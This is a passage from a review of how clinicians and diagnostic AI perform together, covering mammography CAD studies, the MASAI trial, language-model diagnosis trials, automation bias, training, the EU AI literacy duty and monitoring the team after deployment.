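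The AI's mistakes can also be too rare to study. If it errs in 2% of cases, a 240-case study contains about five errors. If a reader overrules two of them, the estimated r2 (the team's accuracy when the AI is wrong) is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. Ten readers would produce 50 readings of the AI's errors, but these would cover the same five cases, so one obvious error could still shift the average by up to 20 points.

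The overall result would not reveal the problem either. At an AI error rate of 2%, a fall in r2 from 80% to 20% lowers team accuracy by 1.2 points, well within the margin of error in the earlier example. A study could report that AI helps even if its readers accept most of the AI's errors.

If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a natural sample would need about 2,500 cases to include 50 errors. A study can use fewer cases by adding errors on purpose, measuring clinicians' accuracy separately when the AI is right (r1) and when it is wrong (r2), and then weighting the two by the error rate expected in practice. Suppose a quarter of the study's cases contain an AI error, r1 is 95% and r2 is 40%. Raw accuracy in the study is 81%, but at a 2% error rate it would be 94%. The weighting corrects for the number of errors but not for their effect on clinicians, who may become suspicious of a system that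 is wrong in a quarter of cases. The study also has to include the kinds of error the product makes in practice, both missed lesions and false marks.

### What randomised trials in live care add

A trial in live care removes several of these difficulties. Conditions appear as often as they normally do, the AI makes mistakes at its usual rate, and clinicians work under their usual pressure with real consequences. Randomisation makes the two groups of patients comparable, apart from chance differences. No clinician has to judge the same patient twice, so no washout period is needed. Investigators can also follow patients over time to see which diagnoses were missed.

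Some of the clearest results come from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which endoscopists used software that highlights possible polyps during the procedure. Among 685 patients, Repici and colleagues found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of those examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. Among 1,058 patients, Wang and colleagues found rates of 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. The increase in the first trial came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed colorectal cancer.

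Live trials compare whole ways of working and usually do not record what the clinician would have decided without the AI. Without that record, researchers can't determine whether a missed cancer was an omission error or one the clinician would have missed anyway. Reader studies are better for finding out why a team fails, although trials are better for measuring whether patients are better off with the AI.

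### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The first large experiment in pairing radiologists with detection software began in 1998, when the FDA approved a computer-aided detection (CAD) product. It marked places on a mammogram where it found patterns suggestive of cancer. The radiologist was supposed to read the image first, then look at the marks and decide whether to change the assessment.

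Much of the evidence behind the approval appears in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues, 2000). The researchers collected earlier mammograms of women whose cancers radiologists had found at a later screening. A panel judged that 115 of these earlier mammograms should have led to a recall, and the software marked the cancer on 89 of them, or 77%. A separate comparison found no rise in recalls after radiologists began to use CAD. However, the 77% measures the software's standalone performance, not how often a radiologist would have noticed the right mark among the false ones and acted on it.

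*Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) came closer to testing radiologists and software together. Radiologists at one practice read 12,860 mammograms, first without the software's marks and then with them. They found 41 cancers on the first reading and eight more after seeing the marks, an increase of 19.5%, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The study had no separate control group, and part of the increase may have occurred because radiologists read less carefully the first time, knowing they would get a second look.

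Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms of women in Medicare. The first large study of how it performed in ordinary practice did not come out until 2007.

In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms performed on 222,135 women at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after, and use the other facilities to check for general trends. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied the digital mammography that followed.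 They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009.

| Measure | Fenton and colleagues, before CAD | Fenton and colleagues, after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
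| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the earlier study, the fall in specificity was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance. Biopsies went up by about 20%, but the number of cancers found barely changed. The share of positive readings that turned out to be cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, close to the 4% in the worked example above. Only seven facilities had adopted CAD, and some of their radiologists may still have been learning to use it.

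Inexperience is a less convincing explanation for the later results, because CAD was routine by then. CAD no longer led to extra false alarms, but it also showed no sign of a benefit. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). That would fit omission errors. However, neither the women nor the facilities were randomised, so other differences between facilities with and without CAD may have contributed.

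The two studies show that a product can find most of the cancers that radiologists miss, spread through a health system for that reason, and still not measurably improve radiologists' decisions. Neither study proves that CAD harmed patients. A large randomised trial before Medicare began paying for CAD would have been the obvious way to test its effects.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers in Sweden have since run such a trial with newer software. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists assess every mammogram. The women attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

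In the AI arm described by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, the software Transpara 1.7 gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks for suspicious areas only at the end of their reading. They were also told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The 16 radiologists who took part rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

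Screening found 338 cancers in the AI arm and 262 in the control arm, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The false-positive rate was almost the same, and the AI arm had 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always better, because some would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that the AI arm had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of the increase was high-grade and none was in the lowest grade, which is somewhat reassuring.

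The final analysis counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This meets the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The result does not establish a decrease, although Allegretto reports one of 12% in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

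Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, but based on the rates, that arm had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening might have found many of the other 65, and early treatment may help those women. Some may never have caused symptoms, and detecting these raises measured sensitivity without benefiting anyone. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

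### What MASAI did differently

MASAI changed much more than the software, so better AI may not fully explain why it succeeded where old CAD failed. In the United States, CAD usually gave a single radiologist extra marks to consider. MASAI used the AI mainly to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read, so those most likely to show cancer still got two readings. The old products also commonly put false marks on healthy mammograms, while Transpara 1.7 marked only mammograms with a score of 8 or more.

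CAD users were also supposed to read the image before looking at the marks, but MASAI enforced this better by hiding the marks until the radiologist turned them on. The readers were different too. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and they recalled only about 2% of women. Less specialised radiologists might respond differently to the same scores. The trial therefore supports one product in one workflow, and it can't show how much each part contributed.

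Another workflow hides the AI's result from radiologists while they read the images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram this way. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found this better than conventional double reading. Radiologists can't defer to a score they haven't seen, though automation bias could still affect the discussion.

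Trials on this scale take so long that the product may change before the results arrive. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. In a MASAI-style workflow, the new version would probably send more cancers to two readers, which is encouraging, but the study again tested the AI on its own.

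### Clinicians working with language models

The same question arises when clinicians use language models for more open-ended tasks. The trial that set the pattern for later studies is now dated. Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran it in late 2023 and reported it in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual resources alone or GPT-4 as well. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

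The median scores were 76% for clinicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. These scores measure reasoning, so 92% is not the share of patients the model diagnosed correctly. After adjustment, clinicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit.

The figure for the model alone is less certain than it looks, because it comes from three runs on the same six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over the physicians without GPT-4 is 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their prompt repeatedly, whereas 14 of the 50 physicians had used the chatbot once or never. The model received written cases that already contained the history, examination and test results, which in practice a clinician has to gather first.

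Later trials found larger benefits. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises one in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but they spent about two minutes longer on each case. The review does not treat this as proof that language models help more with management than with diagnosis, because the two trials also differed in their scoring and in the information physicians received.

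*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested a different way for clinicians to work with AI. The clinician and a custom version of GPT each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%. The difference between the model alone and clinicians working with it was not statistically significant, but this does not show that they are equally good.

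The synthesis may have helped clinicians notice advice they would otherwise have dismissed. But the trial compared it with traditional resources rather than an ordinary chatbot, so the gain can't be credited to the synthesis alone. Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's mistaken reasoning can degrade a model's advice, which may be another reason to get the model's opinion before showing it the clinician's.

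*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined the chat logs from two randomised trials and found that no input approach was associated with higher scores. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it, some wrote a summary and others asked short questions as if using a search engine. Poor prompting is a common explanation for the gap between the pair and the model, but this finding suggests that giving the model more of the case is not enough, and that what physicians did with the answers may matter more. The evidence about cause is weak because the physicians chose their own approach.

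The broader literature has similar findings. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations tended to beat the stronger partner when that was the human and do worse than it when that was the AI. Newer results for language models in medicine seem to fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis found that people using a model did not consistently do better than the model alone.

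A strong model is hard to improve on because the clinician has few errors to correct and many chances to overrule correct advice. If the model is right 90% of the time and the clinician rejects 5% of its correct answers, the clinician has to fix at least 45% of its mistakes to match it. Matching the model is the right standard if it would be allowed to decide alone. Otherwise, it is more useful to compare clinicians who use the model with clinicians working as they do now, and the later trials are fairly encouraging on that comparison.

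### The objection to measuring reliance

Sivaraman and colleagues think much of this research measures the wrong thing. In a typical experiment, researchers show a clinician one recommendation and record whether the clinician accepts it. In their view, this misrepresents clinical work, where clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, use it to prompt further thought, or ignore it because it arrives after they have placed the order.

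They also object that the AI's task is often only a small part of the clinician's. An experiment may count a clinician who accepts a wrong diagnosis as misled, but in a hospital the same suggestion might lead the clinician to order a test or arrange an early follow-up, which could reveal the right diagnosis. A tool may also be useful for something the experiment does not score, such as explaining a decision to a colleague or patient. Results from testing an AI as an assistant may not apply when the same AI is used as an alarm.

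The objection is strongest for treatment advice and open-ended questions, where there are many reasonable ways to use an answer. It is weaker for screening mammography, where the radiologist must decide whether to recall the woman, and the next chance to find a missed cancer may be two years away. The objection also does not show that wrong advice is usually harmless. Extra tests can catch an error but can also cause harm, and Sivaraman and colleagues offer an argument without measuring how often either happens.

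They suggest keeping measures of reliance but making the experiments more realistic, for example by having radiologists write a report as they would for a patient, and by measuring the clinician's eventual goal instead of agreement with the AI. Such answers are harder to mark. When Goh and colleagues scored written reasoning, they had to revise their marking scheme in pilot tests and have two physicians grade every case. A study that costs more per case will tend to include fewer cases, which makes the AI's rare mistakes even harder to catch.

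## Training users to work with the system

When a reader study shows that clinicians accept too many of a product's errors, the manufacturer can change the product or try to change how clinicians use it. A hospital usually can't redesign a product it has bought, so training may be its main option. Training can range from an instruction leaflet to hours of practice on cases that the product gets wrong, and how much it helps depends on what it teaches.

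| Kind of training | What the user should learn | Failure it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and labelling | Which patients and tasks the system is for, how accurate it was in testing, and where it is weak | Relying on the system for patients or tasks it does not suit |
| Operating training | How to enter data, read the output and respond to alarms | Use errors, such as entering a weight in the wrong unit |
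| General AI literacy | How AI systems work, why they can be confidently wrong, and what automation bias is | Commission errors by users who think AI is nearly always right, and under-reliance by users who dismiss it |
| Practice on this system's failures | What its mistakes look like and how to check for them | Commission and omission errors of the kinds practised |

Instructions help only if users remember them at the right moment and follow them. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, glucose-meter users failed to do this and skipped the disinfectant wipe.

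Training in how to operate a system tends to focus on controls and displays, which a clinician can master without learning when to doubt the output. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, 90% of participants reported that they learned the software quickly. When the software's suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training still reached the right diagnosis two-thirds of the time, but trainees never did. These figures come from only a handful of decisions. None of the participants had any formal education in AI. The paper recommends AI literacy training but did not test whether it would have helped.

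### A trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training

A trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, found that physicians can remain vulnerable to automation bias after a course in AI literacy. The results were published in 2025 as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and in 2026 in NEJM AI.

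All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The registry record, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

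Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

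These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were correct. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they averaged about 62% on the three with errors. Physicians could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did. Those who never opened a recommendation could not be misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

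The size of the gap also depends on the marking scheme. In the plan registered before the trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the best final diagnosis earned two points, but it earned 18 in the record that MedPath reproduces. The heavier weighting lowers the overall score more when a physician adopts a wrong diagnosis. This does not undermine the main finding, because the gap was also clear for the leading diagnosis alone.

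The trial does not show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Without the course, the 14-point gap might have been larger or the same. It might even have been smaller, since the course could have made physicians more comfortable with ChatGPT. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give some in each group correct advice and others flawed advice. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

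An earlier trial in Pakistan has the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians trained in AI were randomly assigned to work with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, a much larger benefit than the 2 points Goh and colleagues found among American physicians. Both groups had received the training, so the comparison measures the benefit of the model, not of the training, although the paper concludes that AI education is critically needed. The physicians without AI also scored far lower than those in the American trial, which left more room for improvement. Even with training, physicians using the model scored 11.5 points below the model alone.

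### Would any wrong advice have had the same effect?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have lowered the physicians' scores, whether or not it came from an AI system. If so, the trial shows that bad advice is harmful, but not that physicians give special weight to advice from a machine.

Some evidence supports this, including Sánchez's example, in which wrong advice did similar harm whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites another study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones. The Pakistani trial can't settle the matter because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

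The fall in accuracy after wrong advice also does not establish automation bias, because it does not show that the physicians gave the advice too much weight. Someone who follows an adviser that is right 95% of the time will sometimes be misled, but may still do better than someone who ignores it. The physicians did not know that the researchers had altered half of the recommendations, so they may have been judging ChatGPT by its usual performance. But if the errors were as recognisable as the researchers intended, physicians who checked the advice carefully against the case should have caught more of them. Recording each physician's diagnosis before they saw the advice would have shown how often a wrong recommendation replaced a correct judgement.

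The objection is fairly convincing about the cause, but the result is no less worrying for a hospital, since patients are no safer if a physician would also have believed a mistaken colleague. The cause does affect what a course should teach. If physicians are generally too ready to accept plausible suggestions, explaining how language models work may help less than practising how to check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's findings. Qazi and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

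### Practising on the system's failures

Some of the clearest evidence for practice comes from simulated control rooms. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed the results of 23 of the engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by looking up readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

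The experiment compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failure. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The second group had also checked the system more often while the aid reported nothing wrong, making about 19 requests for information a minute compared with 14.

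The advantage did not last. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice, against 18% of the others. Those students seem to have learned from one failure during the test roughly what the others had learned in training. With only about a dozen students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference at the first miss is too large to attribute easily to chance.

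For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the repair it proposed. Students who had seen the aid miss faults did no better than the rest. They had learned that it could fail to report a fault, but not that it could misidentify one. Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse result in an earlier experiment. Students who encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more often when the aid reported no fault.

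A radiologist who practises only on the software's false marks may become better at dismissing them without searching any harder for cancers that the software has missed, so clinical training would need examples of both kinds of error. It would also need to teach clinicians how to interpret what they find, because about a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the readings needed to reject it.

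Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways this kind of error arises. Users may not look at the relevant information, may look at it and discount it, or may look without taking it in. Telling people to check more helps only with the first. The other two may be harder to overcome in medicine, because a shadow on a mammogram is much more ambiguous than a reading on a simulated tank.

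Researchers disagree about how much training can help. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects both beginners and experts. But *Check the box!*, a paper on personnel selection, cites a flight-simulator study in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who had not. Slides from the National Academies list 15 studies of making automation more transparent, 12 of which found that greater transparency reduced the harm from automation failures. Transparency here includes teaching users beforehand how the automation works and can fail, but it also includes other methods, so the count does not show how much training alone helps. These findings are compatible if training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

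### Teaching users where a model tends to be wrong

Practice on a few memorable failures may not prepare users for other failures. Some computer scientists therefore look for patterns in a model's mistakes and teach users those patterns. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why this approach has had mixed results. In the earlier study it reassesses, teaching users the patterns improved their accuracy when they worked with an image-recognition model, but not when they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model.

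A pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and if the model is often wrong when the pattern appears. Stringham and colleagues measure these two properties separately:

**coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors**

**error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern**

Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 1,000 scans. Thirty of the errors involve very small lesions, and the system reads another 60 scans with very small lesions correctly. Coverage is 30%, and the error ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. Clinicians who are taught this pattern learn where to be careful, but the other 70 errors fall outside it.

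This also does not mean that clinicians should ignore the system whenever they suspect a small lesion. With an error ratio of e, the system is right in 1 / (1 + e) of the cases that fit the pattern, which is two-thirds here. Ignoring it would improve accuracy only for clinicians who, without help, are right on more than two-thirds of such scans. It would be better to teach the others how to check the system's result.

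Stringham and colleagues used 0.5 as their threshold for a pattern worth teaching. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are now old, but the comparison illustrates how teachable patterns could cover a smaller share of errors as systems improve. If the remaining errors are scattered, a short list of warnings may not cover most of them. The automated methods the researchers tested for finding patterns also gave mixed results, so a course based on them might teach wrong patterns or leave out important ones.

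In Stringham and colleagues' user study, teaching made people better at predicting when the model would fail, but the combined accuracy of people and model did not show a similar benefit. One reason is that people can recognise a likely error without knowing the right answer. A junior doctor may correctly doubt an AI system's reading of a scan but be unable to interpret the scan without help. The teaching could still be useful if the doctor then asks a specialist, which a test of individual answers does not capture. Stringham and colleagues argue for measuring the ability to anticipate errors directly. That would show whether the teaching worked, but a hospital would still need to measure decisions to know whether patients benefit.

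### A classroom exercise for medical students

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a shorter form of training with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students who had done poorly at first benefited most.

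The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those whose accuracy rose and those whose accuracy fell reported more influence than those whose accuracy had not changed. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement, which is what the exercise most needed to teach.

The results provide little evidence of the lecture's effect, because all the students attended it. The rise in accuracy could be entirely due to the chatbot. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining such teaching with case practice and a faculty-led discussion. The discussion could give students the feedback they lacked, especially if it showed them which of their changes had been mistakes. A later trial could test this by giving only some students the discussion and then comparing how the two groups respond to new errors.

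### Why the effects are small or fade

Even successful training may barely change overall accuracy. In the formula for team accuracy given earlier, training that makes clinicians more sceptical improves the result only if:

**(1 − a) × gain in r2 > a × loss in r1**

Suppose a course raises r2 (the team's accuracy when the system is wrong) by 20 percentage points and does not affect r1 (the team's accuracy when the system is right). If the system is right 90% of the time (a = 0.90), the team's overall accuracy rises by only 2 points. A trial would need many readers and cases to detect a gain that small.

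The more accurate the system, the more easily a loss of trust in its correct advice cancels the benefit of training. If the system is right 98% of the time, a one-point fall in r1 outweighs a 40-point rise in r2. Training could still be worthwhile if the errors it helps users catch are more dangerous than the ones it introduces. Trials of training should therefore report r1 and r2 separately and say which kinds of error changed.

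Clinicians also get little chance to practise what they have learned. Suppose five women in every thousand screened have cancer, and the software misses one of the five. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will see about five of these misses. The radiologist may learn about the ones they also missed only months or years later, if at all. The software is right thousands of times, which gives the radiologist good reason to rely on it. In the spacecraft simulation, by contrast, students received feedback after each 20-minute training unit.

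Lessons can fade soon after training. In another process-control experiment, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours and were tested a week later. Some trained with a reliable aid, some with one that missed faults, and some with one that misdiagnosed them. The three groups trusted the aid to different degrees after training, but those differences disappeared during the test. Participants whose aid had missed faults in training were also very prone to automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Clinicians may work with a product for years after their training, and some may lose the unaided skills they need to check it. This is one argument for requiring regular practice without AI.

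Knowing about a bias does not remove it, either. A biased judgement feels much like a sound one at the time, and clinicians have to notice that they need to check before any lesson about checking can help. Telling them to check everything is unrealistic, because the checks would take up much of the time that the system was supposed to save. The Pakistani researchers' next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, instead added cues to the recommendations themselves.

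Staff turnover weakens a training programme even if nobody forgets anything. If a department replaces 20% of its staff each year and trains people only when it introduces the system, about half of the staff will be untrained after three years (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). Repeating the course for new staff solves this but makes training a recurring expense.

An update can make what clinicians learned in training wrong. Suppose they have learned that an AI system often misses small lesions, and a new version finds them but raises more false marks. Clinicians who follow the old lesson will spend time searching where the system is now reliable, and may accept the new false marks. The difference between the patterns for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o shows how much errors can change between versions. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends making departures from an earlier design clear to existing users.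 Users of a diagnostic system would need to know which errors have become more or less common, as well as what has changed on the screen. The manufacturer would have to test for those changes in errors before it could report them.

These problems also occur outside AI. Specialists in healthcare improvement commonly regard education as necessary but insufficient, because it rarely changes behaviour for long on its own. Lectures and handouts are cheap and popular but tend to achieve little. More active methods usually work better, but hospitals use them less because they take more staff time. Specialists often advise making the right action the easy one, which education cannot do. For example, even after the best possible course, a radiologist with a full list of patients still has to search the areas that the software left unmarked.

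A completed course should not count as proof that a risk is under control. Clinicians need training to operate an unfamiliar device and allow for its limits, but training is a weaker safeguard against plausible but wrong advice, because they have to recognise the problem anew in each case. A hospital that relies on training to guard against such advice should test clinicians on new cases some months later, including cases where the system is right, to distinguish better judgement from general suspicion.

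### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI literacy. It applies to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work, such as a hospital that uses AI to read scans. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The amendment weakened the AI literacy duty without abolishing it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that organisations previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the law does not require them to guarantee a sufficient level for each individual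 or achieve any specific outcome.

The new wording is more realistic in one respect, since no employer can guarantee what every member of staff understands. But Article 4 does not set a number of hours, a syllabus or a pass mark. It also does not specify how often staff should repeat the training, whether they need a new course after an update, or whether clinicians should practise on the errors of the system they use. A hospital could plausibly comply by offering a general course similar to the one the physicians in Pakistan had taken.

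AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission and member states are to support organisations with practical examples, and that an AI Board is to develop recommendations and common objectives. For clinical systems, a useful recommendation would be for hospitals to include both right and wrong AI advice in training and to measure the decisions clinicians make afterwards, since attendance records would show only that staff had attended a course.

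## Monitoring the team in routine use

Clinicians who did well in a reader study and trained on the system's errors may work with it differently a year later. Drift is any change over time in the patients, the system or the users that makes earlier test results invalid. Hospitals monitor the team to find out whether drift has made its decisions worse, but they have little detailed guidance on how to do this. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring after deployment. The reviews offered no consensus on what to measure, when to act or what action to take, and little mature evidence from systems in routine care. Their agreement on the need for monitoring may also be weaker evidence than it appears, because they may draw on many of the same sources.

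### Why monitoring the model is not enough

Model monitoring usually covers the system's inputs (such as patients' ages or the type of scanner), its outputs (such as the share of scans it flags) and its accuracy against later diagnoses. In the formula for team accuracy, these measurements track a, the system's accuracy, but not r1 and r2, the team's accuracy when the system is right and when it is wrong.

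Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, r1 is 95% and r2 is 60%. The team is then right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than the system alone. If clinicians gradually stop checking and r2 falls to 40%, the team is right 89.5% of the time, slightly less often than the system alone. The system's inputs, outputs and accuracy have not changed, so a dashboard that shows only those would not show the decline.

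Incident reports can fill part of the gap. AHRQ advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their reporting systems and give staff a clear way to flag worrying outputs. This works best for commission errors, because the wrong advice is on record. Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that omission errors leave no such record. If the software marks nothing on a chest X-ray and the radiologist misses a nodule, the incident report shows an ordinary oversight, and nobody has a reason to list the AI as a cause.

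Karraz and Shahin call the underlying tendency "AI omission trust": clinicians treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. They present it as a hypothesis, but it fits the results of Taib and colleagues, whose mammography readers found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed. Making clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice can help if the rule covers every case, because a radiologist who has to judge each scan before seeing whether the software marked it must search the unmarked scans too. Karraz and Shahin claim that the rule can't help, because a silent system gives no advice to hold back, but that is true only if the rule applies just to flagged cases.

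### What each signal can show

Hospitals can follow several signals that come closer to the team's decisions.

| Signal | What a change can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Clinicians reject more or fewer of the system's recommendations | Whether the rejected recommendations were wrong |
| Changes after advice | The output alters more or fewer of the judgements that clinicians had already recorded | Whether the altered judgements were better |
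| Reading time | Clinicians spend more or less time on each case | Whether they have become more skilled or search less |
| Disagreement with a second reader | Clinicians' decisions have become less consistent | Which reader was right, and which errors both made |
| Patient outcomes | Patients have more or fewer missed diagnoses, complications or deaths | Whether the team's decisions were the cause |

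The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, because the software often logs it automatically. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking the opposite, the rate at which clinicians and AI agree, to look for overreliance and complacency. But a logged override may not be a real rejection. As Sivaraman and colleagues observed, a recommendation can arrive after the clinician has placed the order, and a clinician who dismisses it may agree with it. The override rate also leaves out cases in which the system made no recommendation.

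Counting how often clinicians change their judgement after seeing the AI's advice shows its influence more clearly, but clinicians must first record a judgement without it. Many products display their output from the start, and redesigning the workflow to collect this data would change how the team works.

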